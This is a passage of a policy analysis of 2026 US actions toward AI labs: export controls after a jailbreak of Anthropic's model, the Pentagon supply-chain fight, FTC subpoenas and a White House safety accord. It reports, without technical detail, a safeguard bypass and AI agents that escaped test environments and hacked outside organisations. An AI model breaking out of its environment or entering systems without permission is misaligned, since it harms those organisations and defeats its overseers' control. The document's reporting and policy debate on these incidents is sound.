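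The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would change the rule by letting BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of items covered by the export regulations. Lawmakers were mainly thinking of advanced chips in data centres, but the bill's wording is broader. Mayer Brown read the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now, since Congress would otherwise have little reason to grant it. A court might give that argument only modest weight, because legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power that was in doubt. Even if the Act became law, BIS would have to show that a model is an item the regulations cover.

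### A military-intelligence rule applied to the whole world

The second legal ground applies much more convincingly to some foreign users than to others. A model that can find unknown software flaws would interest Chinese or Russian military intelligence, and Mayer Brown accepted that the public record gave BIS a factual basis for this concern. But the firm found no precedent for using such a concern to require a licence for every foreigner in every country.

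The German manufacturer is an example of the problem, because it is based in an allied country and wants the model for its own work. To bring it under the rule, the government would have to argue that officials cannot tell which foreign accounts a hostile service might be using, so only a worldwide control would be safe. The same argument would apply to almost any online product with military uses, and it would leave the regulation's list of countries with little purpose.

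Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, also raised a constitutional objection. Courts have treated published computer code as protected speech, and Bullock told Fortune that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". The objection about remote use is probably the hardest for the government to overcome, because it rests on the department's own published advice.

### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

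On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American litigation software company and Anthropic customer, took these arguments to federal court in Washington in a lawsuit against the government. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5 and described the model as integral to its product. Legion also had employees in Canada, so it could lose access under the letter's terms as well as through the general shutdown.

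The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and indicated that it would seek an injunction to stop the government enforcing it. Legion argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers under the Export Control Reform Act, and that a model and its answers are "informational materials", which the emergency sanctions law exempts.

Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so it was never decided, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Spencer Fane represented Legion, and the firm's critical analysis of how the dispute ended may reflect that.

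Courts usually decline to rule on an order that no longer affects anyone, and 18 days is a short time for a lawsuit. The government could avoid a ruling next time too by lifting its controls before a judge has to decide.

### What Kessler told Congress

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the letter before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. He said the letter needed no interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments take part in decisions on export licence applications, but BIS can tell a company that it needs a licence without their formal approval, S&P Global reported.

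This addressed only part of the House members' complaint. Kessler described how BIS issues is-informed letters under its regulations, but the members had asked about the separate process for identifying emerging technologies under Section 4817.

Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told the committee, adding that the government had evaluated the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was another part of the department's job and mentioned CAISI. Anthropic had written on 30 June that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that were supposedly the reason the model was too dangerous to export.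 CAISI has not published its findings.

The NSA's earlier lobbying supports Kessler's claim that the decision rested on more than Amazon's report. But Lutnick acted about a day after Jassy's call, which is evidence against that claim.

### How dangerous was the weakness?

Sacks gave the administration's fullest public account in a post on X the day after the shutdown. He wrote that a trusted partner had found a way through the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* reports his claim that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, so the government acted "reluctantly". Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as saying the weakness could make a "cyber weapon" operable.

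Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the issue. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials had given the company only verbal evidence and that the weakness exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. By 30 June Anthropic had tested several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and reported that they could match what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report.

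Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what counts as a failure. Anthropic had set its classifiers to block many harmless requests as a margin of safety. It said that Amazon's researchers had bypassed the blocks on these harmless requests but not on dangerous ones. Officials saw that someone had bypassed a safeguard on the strongest hacking model in the world within days of the launch. Even a breach that does little harm may reasonably worry a government if it suggests that larger ones will follow.

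Outside specialists mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion to its contents. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not chosen at random. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Few of them could have seen any classified government assessment. On the evidence now public, Anthropic has the better case about this particular weakness, because it named the other models it had tested and the government never published a rebuttal.

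Anthropic changed its safeguards anyway. It trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

### Whether the administration singled out Anthropic

Anthropic was the only lab to receive a letter, although it reported that other companies' models could do the same things. The government reportedly had no plans to control those models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was in a separate dispute with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. Months earlier, Sacks had accused the company of using fear to win regulations that suited it.

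Officials' private comments also suggest that personal feelings mattered. One told Axios, "They screwed us." A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that an "attitude fix" might be enough to solve the problem. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick addressed the final letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, rather than to Amodei, who had been a target of the administration.

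The administration also had grounds for treating Anthropic differently. An official told Axios that other models did not reach Mythos's level, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration. Anthropic said Mythos 5 had the strongest hacking abilities of any model. It had also released Fable 5 to the public, and the dispute over the Korean company had given officials a specific reason to doubt its judgement about access. The White House said the Pentagon dispute was unrelated.

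Two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which counts against the idea that it cared only about Anthropic. But it had given Anthropic an order backed by criminal penalties, not a request. Officials could say the difference was that OpenAI agreed and Anthropic did not. Anthropic could reply that it had 90 minutes to answer, while OpenAI had time to discuss its plans before the launch.

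This evidence suggests that distrust made officials act faster and more harshly than they might have with another company, but it does not show that they invented the security concern to punish Anthropic. The four House members asked for the government's assessments of comparable models from other labs, which would best test whether distrust had this effect.

### What Anthropic agreed to

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick said Anthropic had committed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed "or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as Spencer Fane quotes him.

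Anthropic published more detail the same day:

- For models that advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give the government early access to both the model and its safeguards, along with staff to help with testing.
- It will tell officials quickly about serious ways around its safeguards and share its threat reports before publishing them.
- It will provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research.
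- It will work towards a common voluntary standard for frontier labs.

Some of this continued work that Anthropic had done with the government for almost two years. Either side could leave the agreements that covered the earlier testing, but now Anthropic could lose the right to serve foreign customers if it breaks a promise. The exact terms are undisclosed, and Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the controls and offered no hearing or appeal.

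Anthropic also began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating the severity of weaknesses in a model's safeguards. They would score each weakness on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. The scale would give officials and companies specific criteria to debate, though officials could still ignore the score.

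### Whether the government could do it again

Lutnick withdrew the controls because BIS had revised its view of the risk and Anthropic had made commitments. He did not concede that he had lacked the authority to impose them, and no court has ruled on that question. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could get the next lab to come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models.

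The department could use the same theory against any American lab that serves foreign customers. Mayer Brown warned that a broad reading of it might extend beyond frontier models to other online AI products, especially security tools that attackers could misuse, and to foreign engineers who help run them. The letters do not make clear whether that reading is right or whether the government was concerned only with models that have exceptional hacking abilities.

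BIS could also place models above a stated technical level in 0Y521, a temporary control category for items that the ordinary lists do not yet cover. Every lab would then know which models needed a licence, and the government would be harder to accuse of favouritism. The legal doubts about remote use would remain.

A second order might also work differently if labs learn to verify their users' nationality. Under the first order, Anthropic could have used that ability to cut off only its foreign customers. Verification would spare Americans, but it would also make export controls easier for officials to use, because fewer American companies would have a reason to object.

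## Military contracts, supply-chain designation and consumer protection probes

The government has applied procurement law and consumer protection law to AI companies, though Congress wrote neither with AI in mind. Three months before the export controls of June 2026, it used procurement law, which governs how agencies buy goods and services, to cut Anthropic off as a supplier. By October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI under consumer protection law.

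### The two limits Anthropic kept

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. The Defense Department vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Military users had looser terms than ordinary customers. They could use Claude for offensive hacking and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could identify a target and fire on it without a human deciding to.

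In autumn 2025 the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible in surveillance.

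Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to a supplier having a say in military decisions. At a meeting on 24 February 2026 he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, he threatened to label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

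The two sides had also argued about a real operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive mission abroad. Press reports in the court record connect the mission to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the department before the deadline that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude.

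### The ban and what it means for contractors

In a social media post on the afternoon of 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

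The formal designation, which Hegseth signed on 3 March, was much narrower. It excluded Anthropic from the department's own supply chain, as a contractor or subcontractor. The department also told its offices to remove Claude within 180 days. Hegseth relied on two laws, Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

Mayer Brown explained in March that the FASCSA notice applied only to the department's purchases but covered almost any product containing information technology. The ban binds contractors through a standard clause that they must include in all their subcontracts. The clause covers what a company supplies or uses to perform the government contract, so a defence firm can generally keep using Claude in its commercial business.

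It is less clear whether a contractor may use Claude as a tool and deliver only the result. Justice Department lawyers told the California court that the Section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. They added that the Department of War could forbid this separately. Their assurance concerned the Section 3252 designation, which Anthropic later defeated, so contractors cannot safely assume that it also applies to the FASCSA designation.

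Civilian agencies began dropping Claude within hours of Trump's post. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the measures together would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue and cut its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

### Why two courts reached opposite results

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because challenges under FASCSA go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, while challenges under Section 3252 do not. The two laws also define a supply-chain risk differently.

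| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | The same acts, plus extracting data or otherwise "manipulating" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Judge Rita Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | A panel upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

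Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. She relied partly on officials' language. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth had accused it of arrogance. Michael wrote in a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond beforehand and that the company did not meet the definition in Section 3252.

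The government's technical case had weakened by then. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The government did not dispute this, and its lawyers instead argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Fortune reported that at a hearing in July they said AI models were so "enormous and opaque" that the department could not evaluate them. The same is true of every lab's models, and the government conceded that Anthropic's were no riskier in this respect.

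Lin pointed to officials' behaviour as evidence that they did not really fear sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act also implied that Claude was essential. The threat is weaker evidence than the email, because a government can depend on a supplier it distrusts.

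The D.C. Circuit had signalled its view in April, when it refused to suspend the designation, giving more weight to the military's control over its AI supply during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses. In its later decision, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that FASCSA does not require a bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and those refusals had stopped government users more than once. The majority reasoned that a supplier that can make its product refuse to work poses a risk of "manipulating" it, even if its intentions are good.

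Katsas accepted that Anthropic might have no kill switch, but noted that the department needs new versions of Claude, each of which Anthropic shapes through training. He also rejected the free speech claim because, in his view, the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for campaigning for AI regulation. Hegseth had skipped the advance notice that FASCSA normally requires, but Katsas found that this did no harm because Anthropic later had a chance to respond and did not succeed.

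Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should mean something hostile and deceptive because it appears in a list with words such as "sabotage". Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract. She warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings conflict less in law than their outcomes suggest. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower Section 3252, and it reviewed only the exclusion from the department's supply chain, so it did not have to rule on Trump's government-wide ban or Hegseth's boycott. The rulings disagree mainly about motive. Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas's view because it made the designation depend on a contract term, but Michael's memo counts Anthropic's public statements as part of the risk, which supports Lin's.

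Together, the rulings let civilian agencies buy from Anthropic again but left it shut out of Defense Department work. Lin did not order any agency to buy Claude.

### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

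The full court rehears few cases, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably rehear this one. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favouring the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, but the split decision and the conflict with Lin over motive also give the judges reasons to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority used a dictionary to define key words when Congress's own statements point to a narrower purpose.

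### The order on "woke AI"

The government also sets conditions on the outputs of the large language models that its agencies buy. On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires these models to be truthful when users ask for facts and to be ideologically neutral. The order defines neutrality partly as not favouring "dogmas" such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

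The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned these principles into purchasing rules in December 2025. Vendors show compliance mainly through documents. At a minimum, they must give the agency:

- their policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model's training, risks and limits
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

An agency can ask for more, such as bias test results or the developer's standing instructions to the model. OMB told agencies to avoid demanding model weights. If a vendor breaks the terms and does not fix the problem, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

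Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procurement policies. That month the Financial Times reported that the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, had drafted terms combining the ban on partisan judgements with a licence for "any lawful" use. The draft would have extended the Pentagon's demand to civilian contracts.

Large labs have little extra paperwork to do because they already publish most of it. The standard itself is difficult because people disagree about what counts as a neutral answer on subjects such as race or gender, and the government decides whether a vendor has complied. Trump called Anthropic "woke" when he banned it, but neither his post nor Hegseth's cited the order or accused Claude of giving biased answers.

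### The FTC's subpoenas

In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible consumer protection violations that began that summer, CBS News reported. The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios.

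The FTC relies on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and its benefits do not outweigh that harm.

A lab could be guilty of deception if it advertised safeguards that its own tests had shown to be ineffective. Section 5 applies less clearly to an agent's attack on another company, because the FTC would have to show harm to consumers or a misleading claim about the lab's controls. Subpoenas do not mean that the FTC has found a violation. Even if it does, it usually cannot fine a company for a first breach of Section 5. It normally obtains an order requiring the company to change its conduct, then seeks penalties if the company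 disobeys.

Such an order could still affect how labs build models, and Anthropic has warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and design changes. The investigation is a change of direction for the commission, which in December 2025 cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, citing the administration's policy of removing burdens on AI.

### Ordinary purchasing or punishment for safety limits

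A government can choose its suppliers, and even Lin accepted that the department was free to stop using Claude. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. It argues that a company cannot embed itself in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Unlike Amodei, a president who misuses AI in war can be voted out. The department also had a practical reason to do more than cancel its own contract, because much of its access to Claude came through other contractors.

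Those who see the designation as punishment reply that Anthropic had no veto in practice, because its limits were contractual promises that it could not enforce technically, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier. They also fear the effect on other companies. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, argues that the ruling turns a defence against foreign spies into a way to coerce American suppliers. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may become more careful about airing disputes with the department in public.

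The evidence of punishment is strongest for the measures of 27 February, because a ban covering the housing finance regulator and a boycott covering companies' private business did nothing to protect military systems. The surviving designation is easier to defend, because it is limited to the department's supply chain and Claude's trained refusals could affect an operation. But the department's own lawyers acknowledged that it could tell contractors not to use Claude without relying on the designation. This milder option would have removed the product without officially naming an American company as a national security risk.

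The FTC investigation fits the punishment theory less well. It covers OpenAI, which reached a deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's collapsed, and it concerns incidents that a consumer regulator might reasonably examine. It could strengthen safety by holding labs to their public promises. But labs may respond by promising and disclosing less, because publishing their failures gives investigators more evidence.

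## The 2026 safety accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The heads of the largest AI companies went to the White House because of the same safety incidents that interested the FTC. Six companies signed a voluntary accord there on 29 September 2026, promising to set up checks on their own models. Days later, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, which has since agreed on deadlines with the signers.

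### The agent incidents

The push for new safety measures began after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task on its own, taking actions such as running code or using websites. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had explained how the agents coordinated by 6 August. More hacks by agents came to light the same week.

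*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta reported an incident in August. OpenAI disclosed another involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

These accounts come mostly from the companies themselves. Mascellino mentions no similar disclosures from Google, Nvidia or Elon Musk's xAI, the other companies that signed the accord. Their agents may have stayed inside their test environments, or the companies may not have noticed or reported a breach.

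On the day of the signing, The New York Times published a report based on OpenAI emails. According to Duball's summary, OpenAI ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face breach, and tested without proper security checks after executives asked for faster testing. The day before the signing, OpenAI had stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on television that the company was "pacing" its progress and sometimes chose not to train a model.

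Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and warned investors about the same danger. It wrote in its prospectus that agents' "errors, misalignment, or security exploits may result in real-world consequences".

The incidents came at a bad time for Republicans, who faced elections on 3 November and local opposition to data centres. Several AI executives had also called for slower development.

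### How Zuckerberg's draft became the accord

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the accord and circulated the draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reports by Semafor and Politico. The idea came from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to him the week before at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who gathered support from other executives. Two of Politico's sources said administration officials also helped shape the text.

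Trump and the executives agreed the accord over lunch on 29 September. It has one page of text and one page of signatures. An ANI news agency story, webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), sets out its four commitments. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models must:

- set up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks
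- give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and to make sure that the company fixes what they find

The internal controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a clear response to the summer's incidents. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not list loss of control over models among CAISI's priorities in 2025, but the accord, which the president signed, covers a form of that risk.

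The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. They accepted that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

### Who signed

Trump signed the accord with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk.

Reports differ on which company Musk signed for. ANI and Duball name xAI, while the White House listed SpaceX when it met the signers in December. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) explain in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that xAI is now part of SpaceX, so both names refer to the same AI business. SpaceX is the better name for the signatory because it owns xAI and the White House treats it as responsible for the commitments.

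Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch. Alex Karp of the defence software company Palantir also attended but did not sign, according to *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026).

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, which matters because both develop models and rent out the computing power that other companies' models run on. The signers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the three leading frontier labs, so the accord still covers most of the strongest American models.

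### What the accord leaves out

The accord sets no penalties and had no timetable when the companies signed it. Duball reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He said agencies such as the Justice Department and the FBI would catch people who misused models, but did not mention the FTC, which was already investigating two of the signers.

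Under the accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. The company does not have to publish the findings or send them to the government. California's SB 53 requires companies to disclose more to the public and the state, but it does not require an outside audit.

The accord gives the government no role in testing and does not mention the secret framework for reviewing models before release. It sets no level of risk at which a company must delay or withdraw a model. Each company decides which tests to run, what result would be too dangerous and how quickly to fix a problem.

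The board committee may be less independent than its name suggests. Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who displease him. The accord does not protect committee members from removal or set out what they should do if management ignores them.

Open-weight models create another gap, since a company cannot monitor copies that people run on their own computers. Controls on deployment would have to take effect before the company published the weights.

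Academics gave Rugaber and colleagues mixed reactions to the accord. Shri Narayanan of the University of Southern California thought it balanced regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that the public should put "so much faith in self-policing", and warned that incidents would have worse consequences as models improved. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wanted legal liability and regulation instead.

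The companies had already done or committed to some of what they promised in the accord. It will therefore make the most difference at companies that had no outside audit or board committee for AI safety. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start".

### The order that renamed AI

On the day of the lunch, Trump also signed an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It makes "Super Intelligence", or "SI", the government's preferred term for artificial intelligence in official documents and communications, according to Compton (2026). Trump said that "super" was the simplest and best word.

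The order is separate from the accord and did not create the task force that Trump announced days later. The accord uses the new term only in its title.

Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean AI that surpasses human abilities, but the government now uses the term for every AI system, including customer service chatbots. This could cause confusion in Congress, where Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence in the older sense. A bill that used the word without defining it might appear to ban all AI.

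The same day, at the launch of America.gov, a government chatbot, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth of a technology that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". Vice President JD Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the message to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

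### The Super Intelligence Force

At the lunch, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people might watch over the industry and said he would soon name someone to oversee the accord. By 4 October he had announced the Super Intelligence Force and chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it.

Clayton had taken over the intelligence post only that summer. He is also a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, as Combs (2026), in *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*, notes. His vice chairs are:

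- Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who led the failed contract talks with Anthropic
- Scott Kupor, a Silicon Valley veteran who runs the federal government's personnel office
- Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC in 2025

Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members of the force, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Trump said the force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence*, 2026).

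The force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. This started a 120-day term, which will end on 12 February 2027. Members also commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers on three areas of risk:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses
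- control of models and accountability for them

The force is due to make recommendations to Trump at the end of its term. It cannot itself fine a company or demand access to a model, because Congress has not given it those powers. Agencies represented on it do have such powers, and Kupor suggested that one result might be to divide AI regulation among them. The administration could then regulate AI without a new law, but only as far as existing laws allow.

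### Divisions inside the administration

The force has to reconcile officials who disagree about how much the government should intervene. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that Bessent and Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including voluntary review of models before release. David Sacks and Michael worry that new rules could slow development or reduce competition among frontier companies.

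Michael and Sacks distrust standing rules for the whole industry, but both were willing to use government power against one company, Anthropic. Michael helped cut it off from military work, and Sacks defended the export controls on its models. Bessent's camp prefers a regular process, though it has kept that process secret.

Curi also reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Commerce Department manages the reviews and that one of Google's top models has now been through them, after models from the other two leading frontier labs, Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, the department has a larger role than Trump's June order gave it.

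Kupor denied that the administration was neglecting AI policy or that its members disagreed about the goal. "There is no daylight between the president and anyone else," he told Curi, because everyone wanted America to win. He opposed rigid laws, arguing that they could become obsolete immediately and have unintended consequences.

His argument works best against technical details written into statutes, such as a fixed threshold for training compute. It is less convincing against duties to report incidents or hire a qualified auditor, which would remain useful as models changed.

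### The deadlines of 3 December

On 3 December, members of the force met representatives of the six companies and agreed dates for carrying out the accord. The White House published the dates that evening. The table is based on Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How much authority the team will have |
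| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish its work |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls must all be working |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Who decides whether the standards are strict enough |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene the independent board committee to check that the company is keeping its promises | What happens if the committee does not meet |

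The White House used weaker language for the board meetings than for the other commitments. Companies "will aim" to hold them, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The order of the deadlines also limits what the first reviews can achieve. Companies must hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the auditors to check. A board committee could meet on 31 January, the day the standards are due, and have no audit findings to discuss. The force's term ends 12 days later, so it will probably have to make its recommendations before anyone knows whether the audits find serious problems.

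The dates are still an improvement on the September text. By January outsiders will be able to ask each company whether it has hired an auditor and published its roadmap, and a missed deadline will be hard to excuse. Outsiders would learn more from the auditors' names and contract terms, but the White House's statement doesn't require the companies to publish them.

### Does securities law make the accord binding?

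Kupor and other officials believe that outside audits and direct reports to company boards have consequences under securities law about as severe as those of traditional government oversight. If they are right, the accord could have legal force even though it contains no penalties.

Securities law forbids companies from misleading investors about facts that matter to the value of their shares. Suppose a company tells shareholders that an independent auditor has confirmed its agents cannot leave their test environment, when the auditor has told the board that they can. An agent then hacks a hospital, and the share price falls. Shareholders could sue, and the auditor's report would be strong evidence that the company knew its statement was false. The SEC could bring its own case. Under state corporate law, shareholders might also sue directors who ignored the report, although they would usually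 have to show bad faith.

This gives companies a reason to be careful, especially publicly listed ones, which must report regularly to investors. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Nvidia have long been listed, and Anthropic was listed in November 2026. Unlisted companies make fewer public statements, but they can also face fraud claims if they mislead the people who buy their shares.

Securities law requires companies to be honest with investors, but it doesn't require them to make safe models. A company can tell investors that its agents may cause serious harm and then release them. Anthropic's prospectus already contains such a warning, which makes it harder for shareholders to claim later that the company hid the danger.

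The law also protects investors rather than the victims of a hack. The hospital in the example could not sue under it for the damage, because it lost data and not an investment. Even shareholders would struggle to sue if the company had made only vague promises, since courts often treat phrases such as "robust internal controls" as too general to mislead anyone. The threat of a lawsuit might also make audits less useful, because a company that fears a damaging report can ask its auditor narrower questions.

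Critics also object that the companies wrote the accord and will choose and pay their own auditors. The audits could still have value, since investors rely on audits of listed companies, which also choose and pay their auditors. But financial auditors work to common standards, and their opinions appear in the companies' annual reports. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress also created a public board to inspect and discipline audit firms.

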